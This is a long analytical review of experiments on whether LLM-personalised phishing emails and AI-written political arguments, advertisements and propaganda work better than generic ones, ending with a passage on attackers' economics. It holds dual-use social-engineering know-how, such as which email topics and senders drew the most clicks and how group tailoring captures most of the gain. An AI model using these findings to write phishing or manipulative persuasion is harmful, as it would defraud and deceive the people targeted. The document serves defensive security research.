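Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They used small local models, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial with volunteers. Staff had also been through regular training and had just received a warning, and the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often without one. They conclude that click rates would probably be higher elsewhere, and the effect of personalisation greater.

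The hand-written emails are the best evidence that a better model could achieve more, because they show what a skilled writer can do with the same information. If an LLM reached their 24.2%, its click rate would be about four times that of the generic emails, instead of 1.8 times. But a stronger model does not always help. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm in which GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did about equally well. The Braunschweig experiment used neither model to personalise emails, so this result does not show how much the models used there could improve.

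The argument about the warning is weaker. Without a warning, people would probably click more on both personalised and generic emails, but the ratio between the two click rates could rise or fall. If, to use invented numbers, the rates were 15% for personalised emails and 12% for generic ones, both would be higher than in the experiment, but the ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.25.

The university's training may even have increased the gain from personalisation. The researchers suggest that staff were getting better at spotting standard phishing emails, since the password notice did slightly worse than similar ones in 2024. People who have learned to recognise a password scam may still be unprepared for a fake conference invitation. In an organisation with no training, more people would click on the generic email, so personalisation would add less.

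Because the emails were exempt from filtering, the results take almost no account of what share would normally be delivered, which makes them hard to apply to real attacks. The exemption could also hide an advantage of personalisation, because a filter that has identified one bulk email can block every identical copy, while personalised emails all differ.

Universities are also unusual targets because they publish the names, jobs and interests of many of their staff, and academics have good reasons to open emails from strangers. Czybik and colleagues expect the method to work in other organisations because information about many people is available online, but they accept that click rates may differ. An attacker would find less information to use at a firm that publishes little about its employees.

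### From clicks to losses

Clicking on a phishing email does not always lead to a loss. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns covering 19,341 staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. On average, 12.5% of recipients clicked, but in the campaigns that tested whether people would hand over their login details, only 3.0% did. The two figures cover different sets of campaigns, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most people who click don't go on to give away their login details.

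The share of people who click but stop before entering a password could well differ between the emails at Braunschweig. Someone who clicks on a password-reset link already expects to type in a password, whereas someone who clicks on a conference invitation may only want to look at the programme, and a request for a password could make them suspicious. The few people who answered a survey after clicking on an LLM-personalised email gave curiosity as their strongest motive. If people who clicked on these emails were only half as likely to enter a password as those who clicked on generic ones, the personalised emails would produce slightly fewer stolen passwords, even with a click rate 1.8 times as high.

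The Utrecht thesis also measured how many people went on to complete the requested action. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to do so than emails tailored to the individual, and the thesis suggests that too much personal detail may have put some people off.

A click rate does not show how many people reported the email. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. One early report can let an organisation remove an email from every inbox. A personalised email with an obvious mistake may prompt such a report sooner, but a convincing one may fool people who would have reported a standard scam.

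The value of extra clicks depends on what the attacker wants. Czybik and colleagues point out that a single compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation's network. The generic emails were already good enough for that purpose. At the rates in the experiment, sending them to the 3,310 people who received LLM-personalised emails would have produced about 177 clicks instead of 330. The additional 153 clicks matter much more to an attacker who steals from each victim separately.

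## Whether personal detail or a fitting topic makes people click

The Braunschweig experiment did not show whether people clicked because an email mentioned their own work or because it offered something academics tend to want. Of the other studies that bear on this question, some counted real clicks, while others asked people what they would do or how suspicious an email looked. Real clicks are the better evidence, and they suggest that an attacker can get much of the benefit of personalisation by choosing one good topic for a whole group.

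### One email that did as well as 51 personalised ones

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through university campuses and email lists and randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

| Group | What the group received | Clicked | Click rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
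| Control | One adapted spam email | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | One email tailored to students and researchers | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human checks | A different email for each person | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts and ranges are new calculations from the percentages in the 2026 journal version by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*.

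Inquirer's *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* opens by comparing the AI's 54% click rate with 12% for "generic, manmade emails". It leaves out the human experts, whose emails did just as well as the AI's.

The experts wrote one email and sent it to everyone in their group. It invited students from any field to become research assistants on interdisciplinary projects, appeared to come from a researcher at a well-known university, and gave a deadline. The researchers call this "semi-personalised", but by the definitions used here it is group tailoring, because the email contained nothing about any individual except perhaps the recipient's name.

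For the two AI groups, software searched the web for each person and wrote an email based on what it found. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In the published example, the email praises the recipient's recent paper and invites them to join a research project by a deadline. The offer is much like the one in the experts' email, with personal details added.

When asked why they had trusted or distrusted their email, about 40% of participants in the AI groups named personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. But the AI groups did not click noticeably more often than the expert group.

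The control email was a much weaker comparison. It was adapted from spam the researchers had received, offered a research workshop for a fee, and had to be toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but it could reflect a more attractive offer, better writing or personal detail. The experts' email also reached 54% without personal detail, so the offer and the writing may be enough to explain the gap.

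### Why the tie is weak evidence

With only about 25 people in each group, an equal result does not show that the two methods work equally well. The true click rate for the fully automated emails could be from 0.6 to 1.7 times the rate for the experts' email. At Braunschweig, the LLM's personalised emails had 1.5 times the click rate of its generic email, a difference within that range.

The design may also have left little room for personalisation to do better. According to the 2024 paper, only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their $5 reward within a week. If the other 41 never saw their emails and were spread evenly across the groups, only about 15 people in each group could have clicked. In every group except the control, 13 or 14 did, so even a perfect email would then barely have beaten the experts'. Some of the 41 probably read their email and ignored it, so the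 real limit may have been higher.

A mistake complicates the result further. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran on through the last 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The researchers suggest that the large block of linked text may have caught people's attention, or that the error made the sender seem more human. The difference could also be chance, which would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight. If the error did increase clicks, the experts' email would have had a click rate of about 38% without it, and the AI's emails would have had a rate 1.4 times as high.

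The participants were not typical targets either. They had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers their university and field. They were expecting strangers to email them about their studies, which probably raised click rates on both the experts' and the AI's emails. The 54% is therefore not a reliable forecast for ordinary inboxes. At Braunschweig, where staff had just received a warning about phishing, about 10% clicked on the LLM's personalised emails.

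Heiding and colleagues accept that one email worked well for their small sample, but they doubt that it would work for larger and more varied audiences. Their participants all had ties to universities, and an offer of research work would probably fail in an ordinary company. Someone would have to write a new email for each kind of audience, which takes time. This objection is fair when people tailor emails to groups by hand, but it is weaker when an LLM does it, because an LLM can write one email for nurses and another for accountants as easily as it can write two personalised ones. The attacker would still need to know which group each address belongs to, but that takes much less information than a profile of each person.

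### Four emails about the same coffee shop

An earlier experiment shows how much click rates can vary when nobody receives a personalised email. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) originally planned to personalise the emails, and asked their 112 participants about hobbies and favourite brands. The answers were too scattered to show clear trends, and the researchers wanted to send the same email to everyone in a group. They chose Starbucks as the topic because participants had mentioned it often and a new branch had just opened near the campus.

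All four groups therefore received an email aimed at Starbucks customers, but the click rates, which the paper gives as ranges, were very different:

- 19–28% for an existing phishing email that the researchers found online
- 30–44% for an email by GPT-4
- 69–79% for an email that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant
- 43–81% for an email that combined GPT-4 with those rules

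The emails had roughly the same topic and used no facts about individuals, yet the best human-written email drew about three times as many clicks as the ordinary phishing email. One difference was how well each email fitted the audience. For example, GPT-4's first email did not name the participants' university, but the combined email did. The groups were small, and each click rate depends on a single email.

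The AI's click rate rose from about 37% in this experiment to 54% in the next. Personalisation may not explain the increase, because the researchers also changed the model, the offer and the participants. In both experiments, the human-written email that did so well was the same for everyone in the group.

### A trial with 9,000 university employees

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, with the security team of a large American university. The team sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers. The emails appeared to come from inside the university and bypassed its filters, as if an attacker had already taken over an account there.

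The researchers chose three topics based on attacks the university had faced. One email appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development. Another came from a university address and invited people to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse, for which the university was planning events. The third came from an employee the recipient did not know and offered a remote job. For each topic, GPT-4 wrote one version and a communications professional wrote the other. The next table combines the two versions.

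| Topic | Sent | Clicked | Entered login details | Share of clickers who entered details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Request from a supervisor | 3,031 | 652 (21.5%) | 329 (10.9%) | 50% |
| Eclipse glasses | 3,070 | 259 (8.4%) | 102 (3.3%) | 39% |
| Job offer | 3,028 | 141 (4.7%) | 32 (1.1%) | 23% |

Whether an LLM or a professional wrote the email mattered much less. Across all three topics, 12.2% of people clicked on the LLM's emails and 10.9% on the professional's, a ratio of 1.1.

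Neither the eclipse email nor the job offer used facts about individuals, but the eclipse email drew 1.8 times as many clicks. It had a more official sender as well as a different topic. The best estimate of the gain from LLM personalisation at Braunschweig is also 1.8 times, when both generic emails there are combined. Even two emails on the same topic could differ almost as much. The LLM's version of the eclipse email had a click rate of 10.3%, against 6.7% for the professional's, or 1.6 times as many clicks. These differences are another reason to doubt experiments that compare personalised emails with only one or two generic ones.

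The request from a supervisor did best by far, but it is harder to classify. Its text was a template that would suit any employee, so writing it took no research. But it named each recipient's own supervisor as the sender, which is a personal detail even if the university's public directory lists it. One accurate personal detail may therefore make a message much more effective when it concerns a relationship of trust. The topic differed too, so the trial can't show how much of the response came from the supervisor's name and how much from the request.

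The email appeared to come from the supervisor's real account. An outside attacker could look up the supervisor's name but could not easily copy that. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered their details, and 34 replied. On a scale from one to five, they gave an average of 4.8 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, 4.4 to the email's relevance and 3.4 to its urgency. The email was sometimes relevant by chance, because some of them had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day.

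The table also shows that an email's sender and topic can affect conversion as well as clicks. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request then entered their login details, compared with less than a quarter for the job offer. The supervisor's request therefore drew ten times as many sets of login details as the job offer, but only 4.6 times as many clicks. Personalisation could also raise or lower conversion, but Heiding and colleagues' experiments can't show which because neither collected passwords.

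### What people say they would do

Surveys can vary the amount of personal detail more precisely than field experiments, because nobody in a survey receives a deceptive message unknowingly. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia and colleagues ran a survey that ended in May 2025 and collected 1,436 ratings of emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information. Participants chose whether they would open each email's link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

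| Information in the email | Would open the link | Convincingness out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workplace only | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Name and job title added | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Job responsibilities added | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Coworker and shared project added | 43.0% | 64.3 |

People's stated willingness to click rose on average with the level of personal detail, but only the highest level clearly raised it. At the two middle levels, the increases over the workplace-only emails were small enough to be due to chance. Even the full set of details raised willingness by a factor of only 1.35 over the workplace-only emails, which were already tailored to a group.

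The highest level also required information that an attacker would struggle to find. An attacker searching the web may find someone's job title more easily than the name of the colleague they are working with this month, but the job title made no clear difference.

GPT-4o often got the context wrong even when it had accurate information. Participants mentioned personal detail or relevance 329 times in their written comments, and a third of those mentions were negative. One person pointed out that an email referred to lesson plans, which were not part of their job. Others objected that the details were too vague, or that a real request would have come through Microsoft Teams or by phone.

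Personal detail may also help attackers by making people less likely to report an email. Among people who said they would not open the link, 37% said they would report the workplace-only email, compared with 28% for the one that mentioned a coworker and project. More said they would delete the personalised email instead. If people behaved this way at work, security teams would get fewer warnings about a personalised campaign. But the choices were hypothetical and "ignore" was not an option, so the survey does not reliably show how often people would really click or report.

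News reports in September 2026 made similar evidence sound stronger. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that AI messages "fooled people" about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. The research, from Brigham Young University in Utah, appears to be the work that *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) first described as a pilot study of text messages. According to Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), participants gave some personal information, cybersecurity students used it to write messages with and without GPT-4, and the participants ranked the messages by how convincing they were. In the pilot, participants also marked which messages they would click on, but neither task tested whether the messages actually deceived them.

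Both the AI and the human messages in that study were personalised, so the difference between 28% and 21% concerns who wrote them. It doesn't show whether personalisation beats a good generic message. People found messages about their jobs the most convincing, which is more relevant here. A job is a personal fact, but thousands of people may share it, so an attacker could write one message for all of them.

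KSL also reported that people were 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a coworker as on one from a generic organisation. That number probably comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, where the odds of choosing to open the link were 2.29 times as high at the highest level of detail as at the lowest. Odds are the number of people who would click divided by the number who would not, so comparing them exaggerates the difference in likelihood when many people would click. Participants would have opened the link in 47% of the emails that mentioned their coworker and 31% of those from a department or organisation, or 1.5 times as often. Even that ratio does not isolate the effect of the coworker's name, because the language model chose who each email seemed to come from, and every email that mentioned the coworker also contained the other personal details.

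### Ratings from people who were not the targets

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used language models to write emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. For ethical reasons, they did not send the emails. Instead, they recruited 70 other people to rate screenshots. Half of these raters saw the AI-written emails, and half saw real phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also saw harmless business emails.

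On a scale from one to five, the average suspicion score was 2.75 for the AI's emails and 4.44 for the real phishing. The AI's emails scored slightly lower than the harmless emails that the same people rated, which averaged 3.11. But the researchers did not include an AI-written email without personal details, so the comparison can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of fluent writing. In their automated assessment, almost all of the AI's emails sounded natural, compared with only about half of the real phishing emails.

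Comparing the AI's own emails with each other is more useful. Those that raters considered more personalised tended to seem less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. However, there were only 35 emails, and the type of scam also varied. Romantic approaches and threats were among the most suspicious, and they are also harder to connect naturally to someone's posts.

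The raters could not tell whether the personal details were true. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that a typical email contained only one or two facts from the target's profile, while most of the 17 to 50 names, places and organisations in it were invented. An outsider may take an invented friend or event as a sign that the sender is well informed, but the target would know it was wrong. In *Engineered Persuasion*, wrong details like these were what made people suspicious. Outsiders' ratings therefore probably overstate how well such emails would work.

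### How much group tailoring captures

In Heiding and colleagues' experiment with 101 people, group tailoring accounted for the entire increase in click rate from 12% to 54%. Excluding the emails with the faulty link, it accounted for 27 of the 42 percentage points, or about two thirds. Both figures are based on a single email and a few clicks, but they are the only figures available from an experiment that compared a poor generic email, an email well tailored to a group, and personalised emails on real people.

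The results at Braunschweig are compatible with this. Czybik and colleagues reported that LLM personalisation almost tripled clicks. But their counts for people with public information show a gain of about 1.8 times, with a range from 1.2 to 2.5, over emails that already suited university staff. A true gain between 1.2 and 1.7 times would fit both experiments. The gain may also depend on the quality of the group email. Personalised emails may easily beat a routine password notice but draw few more clicks than an attractive offer of research work. The trial with 9,000 employees fits this idea, since one email without personal facts drew nearly twice as many clicks as another, although the two differed in sender as well as topic.

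A well-tailored group email probably captures most of the gain in clicks over a crude generic one. Adding personal detail may increase clicks by up to about half, but this is much less certain. Both conclusions apply mainly to universities, where many people share interests and routines. In a more mixed population, a single topic would suit fewer people, so choosing a topic for each person could be worth more.

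To settle the question, an experiment would have to separate two uses of personal information. An attacker can use it to choose a topic that the target cares about, and can also mention it in the email to seem well informed. The personalised emails at Braunschweig did both. Researchers could separate the effects by randomly assigning people to four kinds of email:

- a standard notice that could go to anyone
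- an email on a topic that suits the whole group
- an email on a topic chosen for the individual, with no personal details in the text
- the same email with accurate personal details added

If adding the details made no difference, attackers would gain only from matching topics to people, and they could do much of that by sorting targets into groups. The test would need dozens of different emails of each kind, so that one unusually good or bad message could not determine the result. The researchers should also record who enters a password and who reports the email.

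Such an experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 6% to 9%, researchers would need about 1,200 people for each kind of email, which a single large university could provide. Detecting a rise from 6% to 7.2% would take about 6,700 people for each kind, which probably means combining several organisations. Trials outside a single university are feasible, since Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) have already tested LLM-written phishing emails on employees of three organisations in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*. Ethics may be a harder problem than size. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field experiment would have meant sending real workplaces deceptive messages that named people's colleagues. Researchers could avoid much of that risk by using only public information about each person's own work, but they would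 then learn little about the kind of detail that made the clearest difference in the survey.

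## Whether personalisation makes arguments more persuasive

In experiments, personalisation adds very little to the persuasiveness of political arguments, and the results for advertising are mixed. These experiments test how well personalisation works when a message has to change what people think or want, whereas a phishing email only has to prompt one quick action.

### A gain of less than half a point

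For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9.4 points.

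The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations:

- They gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine further facts, such as age, education and political party.
- They trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, with the same personal data to guide it.

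On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is real, but it is only about 5% of the total effect. Someone trying to shift public opinion could achieve as much by holding 5% more conversations without personal data.

Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Points added |
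|---|---:|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of one written message from it | 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one written message from it | 2.94 |
| Training to choose persuasive replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
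| Training to choose persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Persuasion training appears to increase persuasiveness much more than personalisation does only in open-source models. In commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, it increased persuasiveness only slightly more than personalisation did.

Even without personal data, a model could respond to what the participant wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. Conversation may be more persuasive than a written message partly because the model adapts to the person as they talk, but the experiments did not separate this from the other benefits of a longer exchange.

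Several of the most effective methods also made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM to check 466,769 factual claims and tested its judgements against those of professional fact-checkers. The LLM rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was instructed to use facts and evidence, and 78% when it was given other instructions. Training open-source models to choose persuasive replies lowered their accuracy by about two points.

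False claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point rise in persuasion. A propagandist has little reason to worry about the loss of accuracy, because the audience bears the harm.

### Customised messages with the same arguments

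In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared single messages with and without personal data. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school education with 1,819. In both, GPT-4 argued against the participant's existing view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written using their age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, home city and politics, among other facts. Two more groups had a short conversation with the model.

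Almost every approach moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than the generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 points. But if customisation had multiplied the effect by 1.8, as personalisation may have done for clicks at Braunschweig, it would have added at least two points and probably been detected.

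The same limit may explain why Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. The same relative advantage would have been only one to two points in Argyle and colleagues' study, close to the smallest difference they could detect.

When GPT-4 customised the messages, it also changed the presentation but mostly kept the same arguments. The researchers had an LLM summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, and the summaries for generic and customised messages overlapped heavily. Perhaps the best arguments are the same for most people, or perhaps GPT-4 could not find better ones for each individual. Argyle and colleagues warn that harder-to-obtain information might make more difference than the facts they used.

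### Tailored advertisements on Meta's platforms

Survey participants are paid to read what researchers show them. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* by buying advertisements on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They call the advertisements personalised, but each one was tailored to a whole demographic group rather than to an individual.

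The researchers tested advertisements for a newspaper article separately on women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over, all in the UK. LLMs wrote a generic version and three tailored to each group. One adapted the style, another added themes meant to appeal to the group, and the third emphasised the parts of the article most likely to interest it. A fifth version had an image and no text. The table shows what share of the people reached responded, for instance by liking or sharing the advertisement.

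| Audience | Image only | Generic text | Tailored style | Added themes | Tailored emphasis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 or over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant effect overall, and tailoring the style significantly reduced responses among older people. A rough new calculation from the rounded rates gives a response rate of 22.0% for all the tailored advertisements and 20.6% for the generic ones, a ratio of 1.07 (95% range 0.98 to 1.17). The image without text got 20.7%, so the wording may have mattered too little for any kind of tailoring to show much benefit.

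The test was not a true randomised experiment either. Meta's software divided the audience between the versions, then showed each version to the people in that group it predicted were most likely to respond. Any difference therefore reflects both the wording and Meta's choice of who saw it.

El Fraihi and colleagues examined that choice separately by running advertisements without specifying an audience. Men made up 63% of the people who saw the image alone, but only 54% of those who saw text in a style meant for women. Tailoring could also reduce the intended group's share of the audience. People aged 55 or over made up 14% of the audience for the image, but about 8% for text that addressed them in a tailored style or with added themes. Tailoring can therefore change who sees a message even when it does not change how they respond.

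### Evidence in favour of personalisation

The best-known evidence that personalisation makes arguments more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person without it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

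That comparison replaces a human opponent with GPT-4 and also adds personal data. Measuring the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported a significant difference, but the researchers had made a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) puts the gain in odds at 49%, with a range from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The experiment therefore does not show whether personal data gave GPT-4 a large advantage or almost none.

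The 81% figure is still used as a measure of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which came out a month after the correction, cites it as evidence of a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization".

There is broader support from advertising research. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally changed people's attitudes and intentions more than generic ones did. People saw the personalised advertisements as more relevant, which explained the advantage. But an advertiser can make an advertisement more relevant by choosing a product the person already wants, without making a better argument for it. People also don't always buy what they intend to buy.

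Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* reports that, in a study of 21,000 consumers, people clicked more often on personalised AI-generated video advertisements than on generic videos or images.

Two experiments on charitable giving used small amounts of real money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short appeals for cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals suited the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, which is again group tailoring. Others were generic or suited a different kind of person.

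In the first experiment, with 658 people, well-matched appeals raised no more than generic ones, and badly matched appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, well-matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic ones. The charities competed for the same ten cents, so some of that gain may have come from the other charities' share rather than from people giving more in total.

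### Why the results differ

Researchers use the word "personalised" for different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that this may explain the conflicting findings, since some studies use people's existing preferences and others use demographic facts. The advertisements on Meta's platforms and the charity appeals addressed broad groups, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models had information on each person's own reasons for holding a view. None of the experiments on political opinion used the kind of detail found in spear phishing, such as a colleague's name or a current project.

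How well an appeal fits its reader matters, as well as how much information it uses. In the first charity experiment, the human writers were behavioural scientists, who often wrote for groups they did not belong to. The second experiment used the same LLM-written appeals, but its human writers were members of the public who wrote the personalised appeals for people like themselves. They may have understood their audience better, although Caffier and colleagues did not test this separately. The low donations for badly matched appeals resemble the reactions to phishing emails with wrong details.

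The choice of comparison can make the gain from personalisation look larger, as it did in the debates. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference between LLMs and human persuaders across seven studies, but the results varied widely. A comparison between a personalised LLM and a person could therefore favour either side for reasons unrelated to personal data. The measured gain also depends on how strong the generic message is, as in the phishing experiments.

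Finally, the studies measure different outcomes, and people may like a message without acting on it. El Fraihi and colleagues showed their advertisements to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults all preferred the generic version, even though it did no better on Meta's platforms. Older people expected others their age to prefer the tailored style, but that style significantly reduced responses in their age group. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality in charity conversations affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

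### More articles, equally persuasive

Some evidence about output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets, changing little more than the name of the source. It then began using an LLM to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the change.

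After the site adopted AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The baseline is the site's busier months before the change, because output had dropped just before it adopted AI. The site also covered a wider range of topics and drew on more kinds of sources. Other changes that weren't visible from outside may have happened at the same time, so AI may not be the only cause.

The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the website equally credible. The older articles were mostly copied from human writers, so the result suggests that the LLM's rewriting did not make the articles noticeably less persuasive.

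DC Weekly published 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 650 a week. By comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a Russian operation in 2016 that needed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. That operation also made memes and ran fake personas, and DC Weekly's costs are unknown, so the comparison does not show how much labour AI saved.

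Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the site, so publishing more articles may not have meant reaching more people. The site's greatest known successes were a small number of invented stories, including one about Ukraine's president buying yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. The researchers think the steady flow of ordinary articles mainly made the site look like a real news outlet. If so, the extra articles helped by making the site more believable rather than by each persuading readers.

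Getting people to see an argument at all can be the harder problem. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot. With some participants, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Many participants had supplied a summary of their preferences from the AI system they already used, and all had spent four weeks getting used to the new chatbot.

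Even so, 40% of the persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. On average, the group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

Limited exposure explains only part of that gap. If the hidden arguments affected only the 60% who encountered them, the average effect on those people was about 0.057, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot had instructions to mention the subject only in passing, so most people also saw a much weaker case. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because chatbots cannot force people into long arguments.

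### Why personal detail may help more with clicks than with beliefs

Personalisation may do more to get people to click than to change their beliefs, because it can make the sender seem genuine. This is an inference from separate sets of experiments, none of which tested the same personal details on both outcomes.

People will often do what an email from their supervisor asks without needing much of an argument. They mainly need to believe that the supervisor sent it. A correct name or a reference to a shared project makes this easier to believe, because a stranger is less likely to know such details. The recipient can comply without changing any of their opinions.

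A political argument has to give people reasons, and telling a reader that she is a 45-year-old nurse gives her no reason to support a tax policy. The writer could use that fact to choose an argument that matters to nurses, but in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 mostly used the same arguments for everyone. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, differences in the number of factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

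The survey experiments also barely tested whether personalisation makes the sender more believable. Hackenburg and colleagues told participants that they might talk to an AI model, and nobody had to decide whether a message from a bank or an employer was real. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore a poor guide to how much personal detail would help a fraudster.

Another possible explanation is that a click is a yes-or-no decision, so a small increase in trust could persuade many people who were already close to clicking, but might barely change an average opinion score. Personal data may also increase clicks by making a message more relevant, as Yeo and colleagues found for advertising, without making anyone more confident about who sent it. And a sender can seem genuine without personal detail, as in the email that Heiding and colleagues' human experts sent to a whole group.

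The distinction between belief and compliance is also less clear in some frauds. The victim of a fake password notice only has to trust the sender for a moment. Someone selling a fake investment has to appear genuine and convince the victim that the investment will make money, so both personal detail and persuasive arguments could help.

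## When personalisation pays for the attacker

An attacker who phishes for money gains from personalising an email only if the personalisation brings in more than it costs. That depends on how much it raises the click rate, how much a click is worth, how much the personal detail costs, and whether the attacker will first run out of money or of people to contact.

### Costs that grow with each target

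In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) divided attacks into scalable and non-scalable ones. The cost of a scalable attack barely depends on the number of targets, whereas a non-scalable attack takes effort for each target. Bulk phishing is scalable because, once the attacker has the infrastructure, sending ten million emails costs little more than sending five million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*).

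In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley put the distinction in symbols. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Doubling the number of targets in a scalable attack costs far less than twice as much, while the cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of targets. Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable because someone has to research each target.

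Because researched emails cost more per person, a targeted attacker must earn much more from each person contacted to match a bulk attacker's return. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the same budget pays for bulk emails to a million people or researched emails to a thousand. The targeted attacker must then earn 1,000 times as much per person contacted. If the research makes each email ten times as likely to succeed, each victim must still be worth 100 times as much.

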